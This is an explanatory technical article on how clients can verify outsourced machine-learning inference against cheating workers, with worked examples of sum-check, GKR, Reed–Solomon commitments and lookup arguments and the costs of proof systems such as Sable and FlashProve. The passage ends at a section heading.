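# Verifiable computing, optimistic verification and coded computing for outsourced machine learning with adversarial workers

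## Outsourced computation and what a client asks of it

In outsourced computation, a client pays others to run a program that it cannot run itself. Machine learning has made this common, because large models need hardware that few people own. The client does not control the machines that do the job, called workers, and their owners can often save money by doing less than the client paid for. So the client needs to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones with much less computation than redoing the job would take.

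Researchers have developed three families of methods. In verifiable computing, the worker attaches a validity proof, a piece of data that lets the client check the answer without rerunning the computation. Optimistic verification accepts an answer unless someone disputes it within a set time. Coded computing spreads the work redundantly over many workers and corrects errors when decoding their results. The families differ in their overhead, in how long the client waits, and in how much of the guarantee remains when most of the workers are hostile.

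### One request, and the ways to cheat on it

Suppose a client wants a reply from Qwen2.5-32B, an openly published language model with 64 layers and about 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that define it). The prompt and reply total 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which the model generates 16. In *Sable*, a paper on proving such replies correct, Solberg (2026) timed an integer version of the model on this job at 1.86 seconds on one 96-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU). At the rental price Solberg cites, $2.50 an hour, the run costs about an eighth of a cent, so a check that costs a dollar is no use to this client.

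The client may be a person with a phone. It may also be a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, where many computers keep a shared record in step. Keeping it in step uses so much computing power that *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) puts the network's net power at about that of a standard desktop computer. The workers are strangers with GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that startups already offer to pay gamers for running AI tasks on idle PCs, though nobody has yet shown that the business is profitable. There may also be a middleman. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that swap in another model to save money, and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

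The easiest way for a worker to cheat is to run a smaller model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible substitutes: a smaller model of the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant (one with extra training), or a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. In the running example, the model fills about 64 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight but only about 16 at 4 bits, so the quantized version fits on a good gaming card, which has 24. To avoid detection, the worker can send only some requests to the substitute, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the real model.

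A worker can also cheat without changing the model. Solberg adds workers that cut replies short or rig the sampling by steering the random choice of the next token. Others may skip the model and make up an answer. The most selective attack is a targeted change to the computation. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) considers a worker that changes the numbers passing between a network's layers just enough to flip the output, or that alters the numerical description of an advertisement so that it ends up next to the wrong products.

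Some sellers of model access probably substitute one model for another already. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On a medical exam benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The audit covered three resellers chosen for their popularity, and Zhang and colleagues note that fingerprint evidence supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it.

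A client may be able to detect crude model swaps by studying the replies, but subtler ones are harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version, and every one scored between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing. The same kind of classifier had earlier reached about 98% on unrelated models and about 80% on different sizes of one family. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reported better results. It compared commercial endpoints that offered nominally the same model at different precision, and from batches of eight replies it separated one pair perfectly and another only modestly (scores of 1.00 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance). The endpoints belonged to different providers, so precision may not fully explain these results. A client also cannot use statistics over many replies to check whether a particular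 reply is correct.

### Four requirements

Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali start from the condition that checking must take the client little work, then set four requirements for any outsourcing scheme.

1. Low overhead for workers. Whatever evidence the worker produces should add little to the 1.86 seconds of the job itself. Otherwise only the owners of large data centres can take part, and a few large owners can more easily collude or fail together.
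2. Support for approximate computation. Machine learning runs on rounded numbers, random samples and other shortcuts, and the scheme should take such work as it comes, without an extensive rewrite into exact arithmetic.
3. Fast finality. The client should soon reach a point after which nobody can overturn the answer.
4. Resilience to an adversarial majority. The scheme should keep working when more than half of the workers are adversarial, meaning that they may return anything at all and may coordinate.

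Finality differs from latency, which is the time until the client first holds an answer. A worker in the running example can deliver its 16 tokens in about two seconds under almost any scheme. If others then have a week to dispute them, latency is two seconds and finality is a week. The wait may not matter to a person reading a chat reply, but it matters a great deal when a smart contract releases money based on the reply, because every later step has to wait or risk being undone.

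Reliability includes both soundness and liveness. Soundness means that the client accepts a wrong answer only with negligible probability. Liveness means that the client eventually receives and accepts a correct answer. A client that rejects everything has perfect soundness but no liveness. Solberg points out that a server can always decline to answer, under any proof system, and that refusals can do harm beyond delay. When a reply involves random sampling and the client supplies the randomness, a server could keep refusing until a fresh random number from the client leads to a reply that suits the server. Every reply the client received would be correct, but the selection would be biased. Solberg proposes counting refusals, or revealing the random number only after the server has committed to answering.

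### Who the adversary is

The classical threat model allows a bounded number of arbitrary adversaries, called Byzantine, who may do anything, even harm themselves. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) gives the usual bounds: older protocols for reaching agreement need more than two thirds of the participants to be honest, and Bitcoin needs well-behaved participants to hold more than half of the computing power. Plain repetition, in which every worker does the same job and the client takes the majority answer, needs more honest workers than adversarial ones.

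A harsher model drops the bound and lets the adversary control most of the workers. This is the natural assumption for an open network, where one party can pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose 100 honest machines have signed up and an attacker registers 900 more identities, all running on one computer. The client picks five workers at random and accepts the majority answer. The attacker controls at least three of the five about 99% of the time, and needs to compute (or invent) the answer only once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme assumptions about how resources and coordination are spread among the participants.

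A company's own cluster has that authority. The company bought the machines and issued their credentials, so an outsider cannot add 900 names to the list and would have to break into most of the real machines. An honest majority is often a fair assumption there, but a flaw in software that every machine shares could let an attacker take over all of them at once.

In the last model, the adversary is rational, meaning that it picks the action with the highest payoff to itself. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) describes a client that pays all workers when their reports agree closely enough and pays nobody otherwise. An adversary that wants the money must weigh the damage it does against the risk of rejection. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) treats the rational adversary as the realistic case, on the grounds that participants in cryptocurrency networks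 generally break the rules for financial reasons and seldom at random.

A designer who assumes that workers are rational might hope to tolerate 50 or even 100 percent adversarial workers, where the Byzantine model allows a third. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* warns against relying on this assumption, arguing that an open system cannot generally be secure if every participant is either Byzantine or rational. Relying on it could go wrong in the running example, where the fee is a fraction of a cent. If a competitor of the client offers a worker a hundred dollars for a wrong reply, a rational worker accepts, and the client cannot tell that worker from a vandal. The assumption is therefore useful only to the extent that the designer knows who else might pay the workers.

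### Merkle roots and rounding

Many of the schemes need a worker to commit to a long computation without sending all of it. The worker does this with a cryptographic hash function h, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, always the same string for the same input. A good hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that it is computationally infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash.

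A Merkle root extends this to a list. For four intermediate results z₁ to z₄, the worker computes a = h(h(z₁), h(z₂)) and b = h(h(z₃), h(z₄)), then publishes the root r = h(a, b). If the client later asks for z₃, the worker sends z₃ together with h(z₄) and a. The client hashes z₃, combines the result with h(z₄) to get b, and checks that h(a, b) equals r. A worker that sent a different z₃ would have to find a collision to pass. If the root covers the outputs of all 64 layers in the running example, checking one output takes six accompanying hashes, or 192 bytes at the common length of 32 bytes each. Merkle roots can also identify the agreed model. In the design of Yao and colleagues, the model's owner publishes one root for the weights and another for the network's structure, so a worker cannot claim afterwards that some smaller model was the agreed one.

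A Merkle root commits the worker to the values it reported but does not show that they are correct, because the worker can compute a valid root from 64 layers of meaningless values.

Hashes also fit badly with the arithmetic that GPUs use. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a fixed number of significant digits times a power, as in scientific notation. When a large and a small number meet, the last digits of the small one fall off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company, has an example with three numbers, 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

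- (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
- 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to a 21-digit number, and subtracting that number does not recover it. This happens because floating-point addition is not associative, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Adding eight numbers of very different sizes in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums.

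A pass through a language model involves an enormous number of long sums, and the order of addition depends on how the GPU divides them among its cores. Sources disagree slightly on what varies. Yao and colleagues attribute the variation to differences between chips and their software, and say that even repeated runs on one GPU can differ. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. It attributes the varying replies of commercial services to batch size, because a busy server processes more requests together, which changes how it splits the sums. The disagreement hardly matters for a network of strangers, because their GPUs and workloads both differ.

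The differences are tiny, but a hash changes completely when its input changes slightly, so two honest workers whose results differ only in the last digit publish unrelated roots. The problem is worse for language models because, as Solberg notes, one changed token changes every token after it. A client that wants to compare such results needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement, but an adversary can then introduce errors that stay within it.

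### A scorecard, read as claims

Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali evaluate the three families against their requirements and propose the game of coding, which sets the tolerance on the assumption that the adversary is rational.

| Method | Low overhead for workers | Approximate computation | Fast finality | Adversarial majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable computing | no | no | yes | yes |
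| Optimistic verification | yes | no | no | yes |
| Coded computing | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Game of coding | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Verifiable computing falls short in two ways. Making a proof can take more work than the computation itself, and most proof systems use exact arithmetic on whole numbers. Optimistic verification requires only some extra hashing from workers, but it needs a long dispute period and can flag honest rounding differences as fraud. Coded computing finishes as soon as enough results arrive and tolerates rounding errors, but its decoders work only when honest workers outnumber adversarial ones by some margin.

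These claims come from the inventors of the only method in the table without a "no", and several are open to challenge. Against proofs, they cite a 2018 paper's limit of around 100 million elementary operations per server, but Solberg's system proves the whole running example on one GPU in 92.5 seconds. Optimistic verification gets a "no" for approximate computation, but Yao and colleagues built an optimistic scheme specifically for floating-point networks. Yes-or-no marks also don't show how much overhead or delay a given client could tolerate.

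The last column needs the most care because it combines soundness and liveness. A valid proof is convincing no matter how many workers are hostile, but hostile workers can refuse to produce one. The "yes" for optimistic verification holds only if at least one honest challenger is watching and objects in time. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, which presents a design for settling disputes over outsourced work, rejects as unrealistic the assumption that even one participant is honest and not lazy, and relies on payment to get the work checked.

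## How a cryptographic proof of a computation works

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, and a client can check a matrix product much faster than it can compute one. If a worker returns a matrix C and claims that C = AB, the client can run Freivalds' check, which picks a random vector r and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. The client computes Br first, so it only multiplies matrices by vectors. For matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, the width of the Qwen model in the running example, multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes about 134 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 79 million.

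Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, where every result is replaced by its remainder on division by p. Here is an example modulo 7, with semicolons between the rows of each matrix:

- A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 0 1]
- AB = [5 8; 15 22], which is [5 1; 1 1] modulo 7
- C = [5 1; 1 2], a wrong answer from the worker

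The client picks r = (2, 3). Then Br = (28, 3) = (0, 3) and A(Br) = (6, 12) = (6, 5), but Cr = (13, 8) = (6, 1). The second entries differ, so the client rejects C.

The client would have missed the error if the second entry of r had been 0, as it is in 7 of the 49 possible vectors. No wrong C has more than this 1 in 7 chance of passing. Let D = AB − C, so that the check passes exactly when Dr = 0. If C is wrong, some row of D has a nonzero entry dⱼ. Once every entry of r except rⱼ is fixed, the sum d₁r₁ + … + dₙrₙ is zero for exactly one value of rⱼ, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Sable, Solberg's system, uses the prime 2,130,706,433, so the probability that a single check misses an error is less than one in two billion.

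The worker must not know r when it chooses C. If it knew r would be (2, 3), it could add 2 and 1 to the two entries of a row of the correct answer, and the corresponding entry of Cr would change by 2·2 + 1·3 = 7, which is 0 modulo 7.

Freivalds' check alone does not help the client with the phone, because the phone would have to hold all the weights and every intermediate result. The check also covers only matrix products. A full proof system has to overcome both limits.

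### Sum-check

The sum-check protocol lets a client verify a sum with a huge number of terms while evaluating the formula for the terms only once. It applies to matrix products because each entry of a product is a sum.

The protocol represents each list of numbers as a polynomial. For example, if the positions in a = (1, 2, 3, 4) are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, the polynomial ã(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ gives the entry at each position. Every list of 2ⁿ numbers has exactly one such polynomial in n variables with degree at most one in each, called its multilinear extension. The client can also evaluate it where the list has no entry, such as at x₁ = 5. For b = (2, 3, 1, 2), the extension is b̃(x₁, x₂) = 2 − x₁ + x₂.

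Suppose the worker claims that the dot product of a and b is 19. The dot product is the sum of g(x₁, x₂) = ã(x₁, x₂)·b̃(x₁, x₂) over the four pairs of bits. All arithmetic below is modulo 101.

1. The worker adds up over x₂ only and sends the resulting polynomial, g₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 8 + 7X − 4X². The client checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 8 + 11 = 19. It then draws a random number, say r₁ = 5, and computes g₁(5) = −57, or 44 modulo 101. The claim is now that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 44.
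2. The worker sends g₂(X) = g(5, X) = −33 + 8X + X². The client checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −33 − 24 = −57, which is 44 again. It draws r₂ = 10 and computes g₂(10) = 147, or 46.
3. The client evaluates g(5, 10) itself. It gets ã(5, 10) = 21 and b̃(5, 10) = 7, whose product is 147, or 46. The numbers match, and the client accepts.

Suppose the worker had claimed 20. The true g₁ would fail the first check, so the worker would have to send a different polynomial, such as 8 + 8X − 4X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 20. At r₁ = 5 this false polynomial gives 49 where the true one gives 44, so the worker now has to defend another false claim. The worker escapes detection only if the client draws a point where the two polynomials agree. Two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d points, so each round gives the worker a chance of at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements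 in the field. Over n rounds the chance is at most nd/|F|, which is 4/101 here. Sable draws its random numbers from a larger field built on top of its prime, with about 2¹²⁴ elements, which makes the chance negligible.

A sum of a million terms takes only 20 rounds. For a matrix product C = AB, the client picks a random point (s, t) and the two sides run sum-check on

C̃(s, t) = Σₖ Ã(s, k)·B̃(k, t),

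where k runs over the shared dimension. The random point does the job of Freivalds' vector, and at the end the client needs one value of Ã and one value of B̃ instead of the two matrices. The worker's extra effort is also modest. Solberg uses a method of Thaler's in which it grows with the number of entries in A and B, and not with the number of multiplications in AB.

### From the output back to the input

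A network has many layers, but the client knows only its input and output. The protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (GKR) checks that the output follows from the input by applying sum-check one layer at a time, starting from the output.

GKR treats a computation as a circuit whose gates each add or multiply two values from the layer below. Number the layers from the output (0) to the input (L), and let Vᵢ be a polynomial that gives the value of each gate in layer i. Let addᵢ(z, u, v) be 1 if gate z adds gates u and v, and 0 otherwise, with multᵢ defined in the same way for multiplication. Then

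Vᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, u, v)·(Vᵢ₊₁(u) + Vᵢ₊₁(v)) + multᵢ(z, u, v)·Vᵢ₊₁(u)·Vᵢ₊₁(v)],

where the sum runs over all pairs u, v. Polynomial versions of addᵢ and multᵢ let the client use this formula at random points as well. Sum-check turns a claim about Vᵢ at one point into claims about Vᵢ₊₁ at two points, and the client merges these into one by drawing a random point on the line through them. After L repetitions only a claim about the input is left, and the client knows the input. If the claimed output was false, then, barring an unlucky draw, so was every claim after it, and the client discovers the lie at the end. For circuits with a regular enough structure, the client's work grows roughly with the size of the input and the number of layers, and hardly at all with the number of gates, as Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, set out.

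Systems built for neural networks treat a whole matrix product as one step instead of working gate by gate. A claim about a layer's output is reduced to one claim about the activations (the numbers that enter the layer) and one about the layer's weights. The activations are the previous layer's output, so the claim about them can be reduced in the same way. Sable's worker runs the model forward once, then goes through it in reverse, from the choice of the reply's tokens to the prompt. The client can check the final claim about the prompt, but it is left with the claims about the weights, which it does not have.

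### Committing to the weights

The Merkle root described earlier would let the client check any single weight. The leftover claims are harder to check because each concerns the value of the weights' multilinear extension at a random point, which is a weighted sum of all the weights in a block. The worker therefore needs a commitment that it can open at such a point.

Sable encodes k numbers with a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code. The code treats the numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree below k and lists the polynomial's values at n = 2k points. This list is called a codeword. Two different polynomials of this kind agree in at most k − 1 points, so their codewords differ in more than half of their positions, even if the original lists differ in a single weight. The worker publishes Merkle hashes of the codewords.

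The worker opens the commitment by repeatedly folding the list in half. Folding with a number r replaces each neighbouring pair (m₀, m₁) with (1 − r)m₀ + r·m₁. For example, folding the earlier list (1, 2, 3, 4) with 10 gives (11, 13), and folding that with 5 gives −4·11 + 5·13 = 21, the same ã(5, 10) that the client needed in the sum-check run. The worker folds the codeword alongside the list, and the client opens random positions (153 in Sable) to check that each shorter codeword follows from the one before. A further sum-check links the value at the folding numbers to the value at the point in the original claim.

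The client still has to know which commitment is correct. Solberg requires the client to get it from a registry that publishes it with the model, never from the server. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from them. Sable in its current form can't keep a model secret, because every proof reveals some positions of the codewords, and after about 19,000 proofs a client could solve for every weight. FlashProve, which Anthropic presented in November 2026, hides the weights, but Solberg notes that each of its commitments can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

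### Lookup tables

Sum-check works on additions and multiplications, but softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, needs exponentials. The activation functions between layers are not simple polynomials either. Proof systems handle these functions with tables. Sable's table lists a rounded exponential for each of 2²³ possible inputs, and the worker has to show that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

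Sable does this with a method called LogUp, due to Haböck. Suppose the table holds 1, 2 and 3, and the worker looked up 2, 2 and 3. Then, for a variable Z,

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3) = 0/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 3).

The left side has a term for each lookup, and the right side has a term for each table row, multiplied by the number of times the worker used that row. The client draws a random Z only after the worker commits to these counts. If the worker had looked up 5, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), no term on the right could match it, and the two sides would differ at almost every Z. The same check works for a table with several columns after a random combination merges each row into one number. Adding fractions takes only additions and multiplications of their numerators and denominators, so GKR can prove the sums.

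The worker can also use a table lookup to prove that it rounded correctly. To show that c is the rounded value of s/2ᵏ, it looks up the remainder s + 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 2ᵏc in a list of the numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) combined sum-check and lookups in a similar way to prove the computation of whole replies from the language models GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

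### Wrap-around

A network computes with integers, but the proof only shows that equations hold modulo p, so a worker could prove a wrong result. Suppose p is 101 and the worker has to round 40/8. The proof checks that the remainder lies between 0 and 7. The right answer, 5, passes with a remainder of 40 + 4 − 8·5 = 4. But 43 also passes, because its remainder is 44 − 8·43 = −300, which equals 3 modulo 101.

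A second lookup prevents this by showing that c lies between 0 and 11. Then 44 − 8c lies between −44 and 44, so adding a multiple of 101 cannot bring a wrong value into the allowed range.

Early proof systems for language models avoided wrap-around by using primes of around 250 bits, far larger than any number in the computation. Sable's prime, p, has 31 bits, so each number fits in a machine word and the GPU can compute quickly, but wrap-around becomes a real danger. Solberg gives the example of a normalisation step in which a sum of squares equals 130,050. Multiplied by 2¹⁴, it comes to p + 32,767, so a worker could pass it off as 32,767, a value the next table accepts.

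Sable prevents this by keeping both sides of every equation below p. Weights and the inputs to matrix products lie between −127 and 127, and each sum in a linear layer has at most 2¹⁵ terms, so the sum stays below 2²⁹. Sable splits long attention sums into blocks of 4,096 positions. It uses extra lookups to limit the size of each rounded result and to ensure that a number is scaled up only if it is small enough. Solberg proves that, within these limits, an equation holds modulo p exactly when it holds for ordinary integers, and that each step has only one acceptable output.

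Such bounds are easy to get wrong. During Sable's development, a randomised search produced false values that passed the checks, which led Solberg to add a missing bound. The bounds also depend on the committed weights being in range. Anyone can check this for an open model, but a secret model would need an extra proof that Solberg has not built.

LogUp also has a wrap-around problem. If a worker uses the same false value a exactly p times, the terms add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, so the check misses the false value. A job of 16,384 tokens makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so Sable splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

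### Removing the conversation

So far the client has answered each of the worker's messages with a random number. This is awkward for a smart contract, and the exchange convinces only the client who chose the numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the client's choices with the output of a hash function. In the sum-check run, the worker would hash the claim 19 together with the coefficients 8, 7 and −4, and use the result as r₁. Changing the polynomial would then change r₁. Anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the whole exchange as one file.

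The hash has to cover the statement as well as the worker's messages, or the worker could change the statement after seeing the random numbers. Sable starts by hashing the weight commitment, the rules for generating text and the prompt, among other things. Proving the running example then involves drawing about half a million random numbers.

A cheating worker no longer needs a client for each attempt, so it can retry in private until it gets a lucky number. In the field modulo 101, this would take about 50 tries. For Sable, Solberg puts the chance of success at about Q·2⁻¹⁰³ for a worker that evaluates the hash Q times. Part of this margin comes from puzzles that the worker must solve before the two weakest draws. For example, the puzzle before the draw of the 153 positions takes about 2³⁰ hash evaluations, which multiplies the work needed for every new attempt.

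Das and colleagues describe another way to cut the exchange to two messages. It uses private information retrieval, which lets someone look up an item without revealing which one. This method needs no Fiat–Shamir step, but only the client who holds the secret behind the first message can check the reply.

### What an accepted proof shows

Sable proves that the committed weights, run through its integer version of the model, turn a given prompt into a given reply under set rules for generating text (temperature, maximum length and stop tokens), with randomness derived from a random number supplied by the client. The proof covers the stopping rule because otherwise the start of any correct reply would also count as correct, and a worker could cut replies short.

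Other systems prove different statements. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a truncated reply passes verification as a complete, shorter one.

A proof shows only that the committed model gives a particular answer, not that the model is good. If the model answers a medical question incorrectly, that answer still has a valid proof. The proof also doesn't show that the client has the model it wanted. If the client takes the commitment from the worker, the worker can commit to a model that takes less compute to run and produce a valid proof for every reply. Sable's proofs cover only the integer version of the model, which sometimes picks different words from the original 16-bit model.

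The client also has to check the input. If the operator puts hidden instructions in front of the prompt, the proof covers a different token sequence, and a client that compares the sequences will reject the proof. The client can trust documents or search results that the server adds only as far as it can check where they came from.

### What soundness rests on

Sum-check is sound against a worker with unlimited computing power, but the parts that make it practical rely on assumptions. Merkle trees need a collision-resistant hash function, a standard assumption that much of the internet also relies on. The assumptions behind Fiat–Shamir and the code-based commitment have been more problematic.

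Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir step treat the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal source that returns a fresh random answer to every new input. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) summarises a 2025 result by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov: for every hash function, there is a circuit, designed around that function, for which the non-interactive GKR protocol accepts a false statement. Because real hash functions are short public programs, the circuit can compute the hash itself and so anticipate the "random" numbers. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the work exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks from it, because the circuits are still highly contrived.

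The attack poses little threat to the running example as long as the circuit is a published transformer that the worker did not design. It matters more if the worker can choose the program, or if the model's publisher is the adversary. Designers cannot rule out the danger just by banning hash functions from circuits, because hash functions also have a legitimate use there. Many systems shrink a long proof by proving that a verifier accepted it, which requires running the verifier's hash function inside a circuit. Solberg plans to do this for Sable.

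Machine-checked mathematics has not settled the matter either. The machine-checked GKR proof just mentioned covers the interactive protocol and leaves Fiat–Shamir out.

The commitment is only safe if the worker hashed codewords, or something close to them. Checking every column of data separately would take a lot of computation, so the client tests a random combination of columns. This works because of a property called a proximity gap. Roughly, if enough combinations f + z·g of two lists f and g are close to the code, then both lists are close to it (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*).

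This holds only for lists up to a certain distance from the code. A list that differs from every codeword in a fraction δ of its positions passes a check of one random position with probability about 1 − δ. The larger the δ that a designer can rely on, the fewer positions the client has to open, and the smaller the proof. The figures below are for codes like Sable's, where a codeword is twice as long as the data. The last column gives the number of positions the client would have to open for about 73 bits of security (a failure chance of about 2⁻⁷³), which Sable gets from opening 153 positions, before counting the puzzle.

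| Distance δ | Status of the proximity gap | Bits per position | Positions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (half the minimum distance) | proved | 0.42 | 177 |
| 0.29 (Johnson radius) | proved | 0.50 | 147 |
| 0.50 (capacity) | disproved right up to the limit, proved at a fixed distance below it | 1.00 | 74 |

Many designers counted on the last row, which would halve the number of positions. In November 2025, Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* disproved the original form of the conjectures behind it and proposed slightly weaker ones. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck's *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (2026) then gave a simple counterexample for the kind of evaluation points that Sable and similar systems use. The counterexample's distance below capacity shrinks in proportion to 1/log n as codewords get longer. Disproving the conjectures removes the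 reason for believing that systems set right at the limit are as secure as advertised, although it does not by itself let anyone forge a proof.

The positive results came in September 2026. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) proved that proximity gaps hold at any fixed distance below capacity, for long enough codes over large enough prime fields. The proof builds on a decoding breakthrough by Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) reports that both results were obtained with AI assistance. Its version of the theorem also covers larger fields built on a prime, provided that the prime exceeds the length of the data, which is true of Sable's field.

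This doesn't yet let Sable open fewer positions. The error in Jeronimo's theorem is n raised to a constant power, divided by the size of the field. The constant depends on how close to capacity the designer wants to go, and Jeronimo does not claim that it is small enough for practice. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026) points out that even the older bounds, with an error of n/|F|, lose log₂ n bits of security, which would be 24 bits for Sable's longest codewords. It avoids this loss by combining the columns differently.

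The security of some deployed systems is therefore less certain than advertised. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (August 2026) acknowledges that such systems aim for 128 bits of security but fully reach it only if the conjectures hold. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, the foundation wants 128 provable bits by the end of 2026, with 100 as an interim target. Sable stays just inside the Johnson radius so that it can rely on proved bounds, which is why it opens 153 positions. However, Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers Sable's exact way of combining codewords of different lengths, and instead relies on an argument that leaves a wide margin.

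The software that implements a sound protocol can still have bugs. In July 2026, Chaliasos and Pham reported in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that their AI auditor had found a serious bug in a library for OpenVM, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs. A missing check let a malicious prover forge any "pairing equality", a type of equation that many cryptographic schemes use to verify signatures and proofs. The proof system itself worked correctly, but the program whose execution it proved accepted forgeries. OpenVM's developers have fixed the library. FlashProve's protocol has a machine-checked proof, but its developers could only test the C++ and GPU programs that implement it.

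## What proofs cost for machine learning models

A proof saves the client work by making the worker do more. In the running example, Sable's prover commits to about 117 billion numbers and makes 108 billion table lookups, in addition to computing the reply. This overhead was far larger in 2024 than it is now.

The usual reference point is zkLLM, a proof system from 2024. By Solberg's account, zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to prove a pass of the 13-billion-parameter model Llama-2-13B over 2,048 tokens. Committing to the weights, which is done only once per model, took another 986 seconds. The pass itself needs roughly 53 trillion arithmetic operations, which an A100 at half its rated speed would finish in about a third of a second. Proving the pass therefore took more than 2,000 times as long as running it would.

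Some accounts made proofs look far slower than this. *TopLoc* (2025), which proposes a less compute-intensive check based on hashes of a model's internal values, estimated that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate. Multiplying 986 and 803 seconds by 2,000 gives those times. The estimate apparently counts the one-time commitment again for every token and uses proving time in place of checking time, although a single zkLLM proof covered 2,048 tokens.

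Also in early 2025, the Verde paper, which describes a system for settling disputes over machine learning jobs, estimated that proving a job takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as simply running it. At that rate, the running example would take more than five hours to prove.

### Sable and FlashProve

Sable proves the running example in 92.5 seconds on the same 96-gigabyte card that runs the model, an RTX PRO 6000. The proof costs 6.4 cents, compared with an eighth of a cent for the reply. Proving four such requests together takes 253 seconds and costs 4.4 cents per request, less than proving them separately, because they share the work on the weights. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds and costs 28 cents. This is 1.57 times as long as the four requests take, though the total number of tokens is the same, because the work on attention grows with the square of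 the sequence length. These times exclude the weight commitment and about 24 minutes of compiling GPU programs on a new machine.

Solberg puts the prover's overhead at 41 to 50 times the time it takes to run the integer version of the model on Solberg's own engine. The factor is about 90 when the baseline is SGLang, an established serving program that runs an 8-bit floating-point version faster.

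The factor also depends on how many of the tokens the model generates. Proving time depends on the total length and hardly at all on how much of it the model generated, but a longer reply takes longer to generate because the model produces tokens one at a time. In the running example, the model generates only 16 of the 4,096 tokens. If it generated 1,000 of them, a request processed alone would take about 38 seconds at the speeds Solberg measured, and the proof would take only two to three times as long as the reply. A busy server handles many replies at once, which cuts the GPU time per reply to about 3 seconds and raises the factor back to almost 30.

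Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of weights. Each token uses about 16 billion of Maverick's 400.7 billion parameters, and the prover's work grows mainly with the number used. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights.

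FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, an 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. That speed requires a batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each, which takes about 223 seconds. A request on its own runs at 17.41 tokens a second, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, so it occupies the GPU for 59 seconds, compared with about 9 seconds for its share of a full batch. Batching saves the operator money, but every client in the batch waits nearly four minutes for a proof.

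Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 times the GPU time of vLLM, another serving program, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The weight commitment takes 39 minutes and can then be used for about 16 million requests, which one GPU would need almost five years to prove.

### Smaller models and coarser numbers

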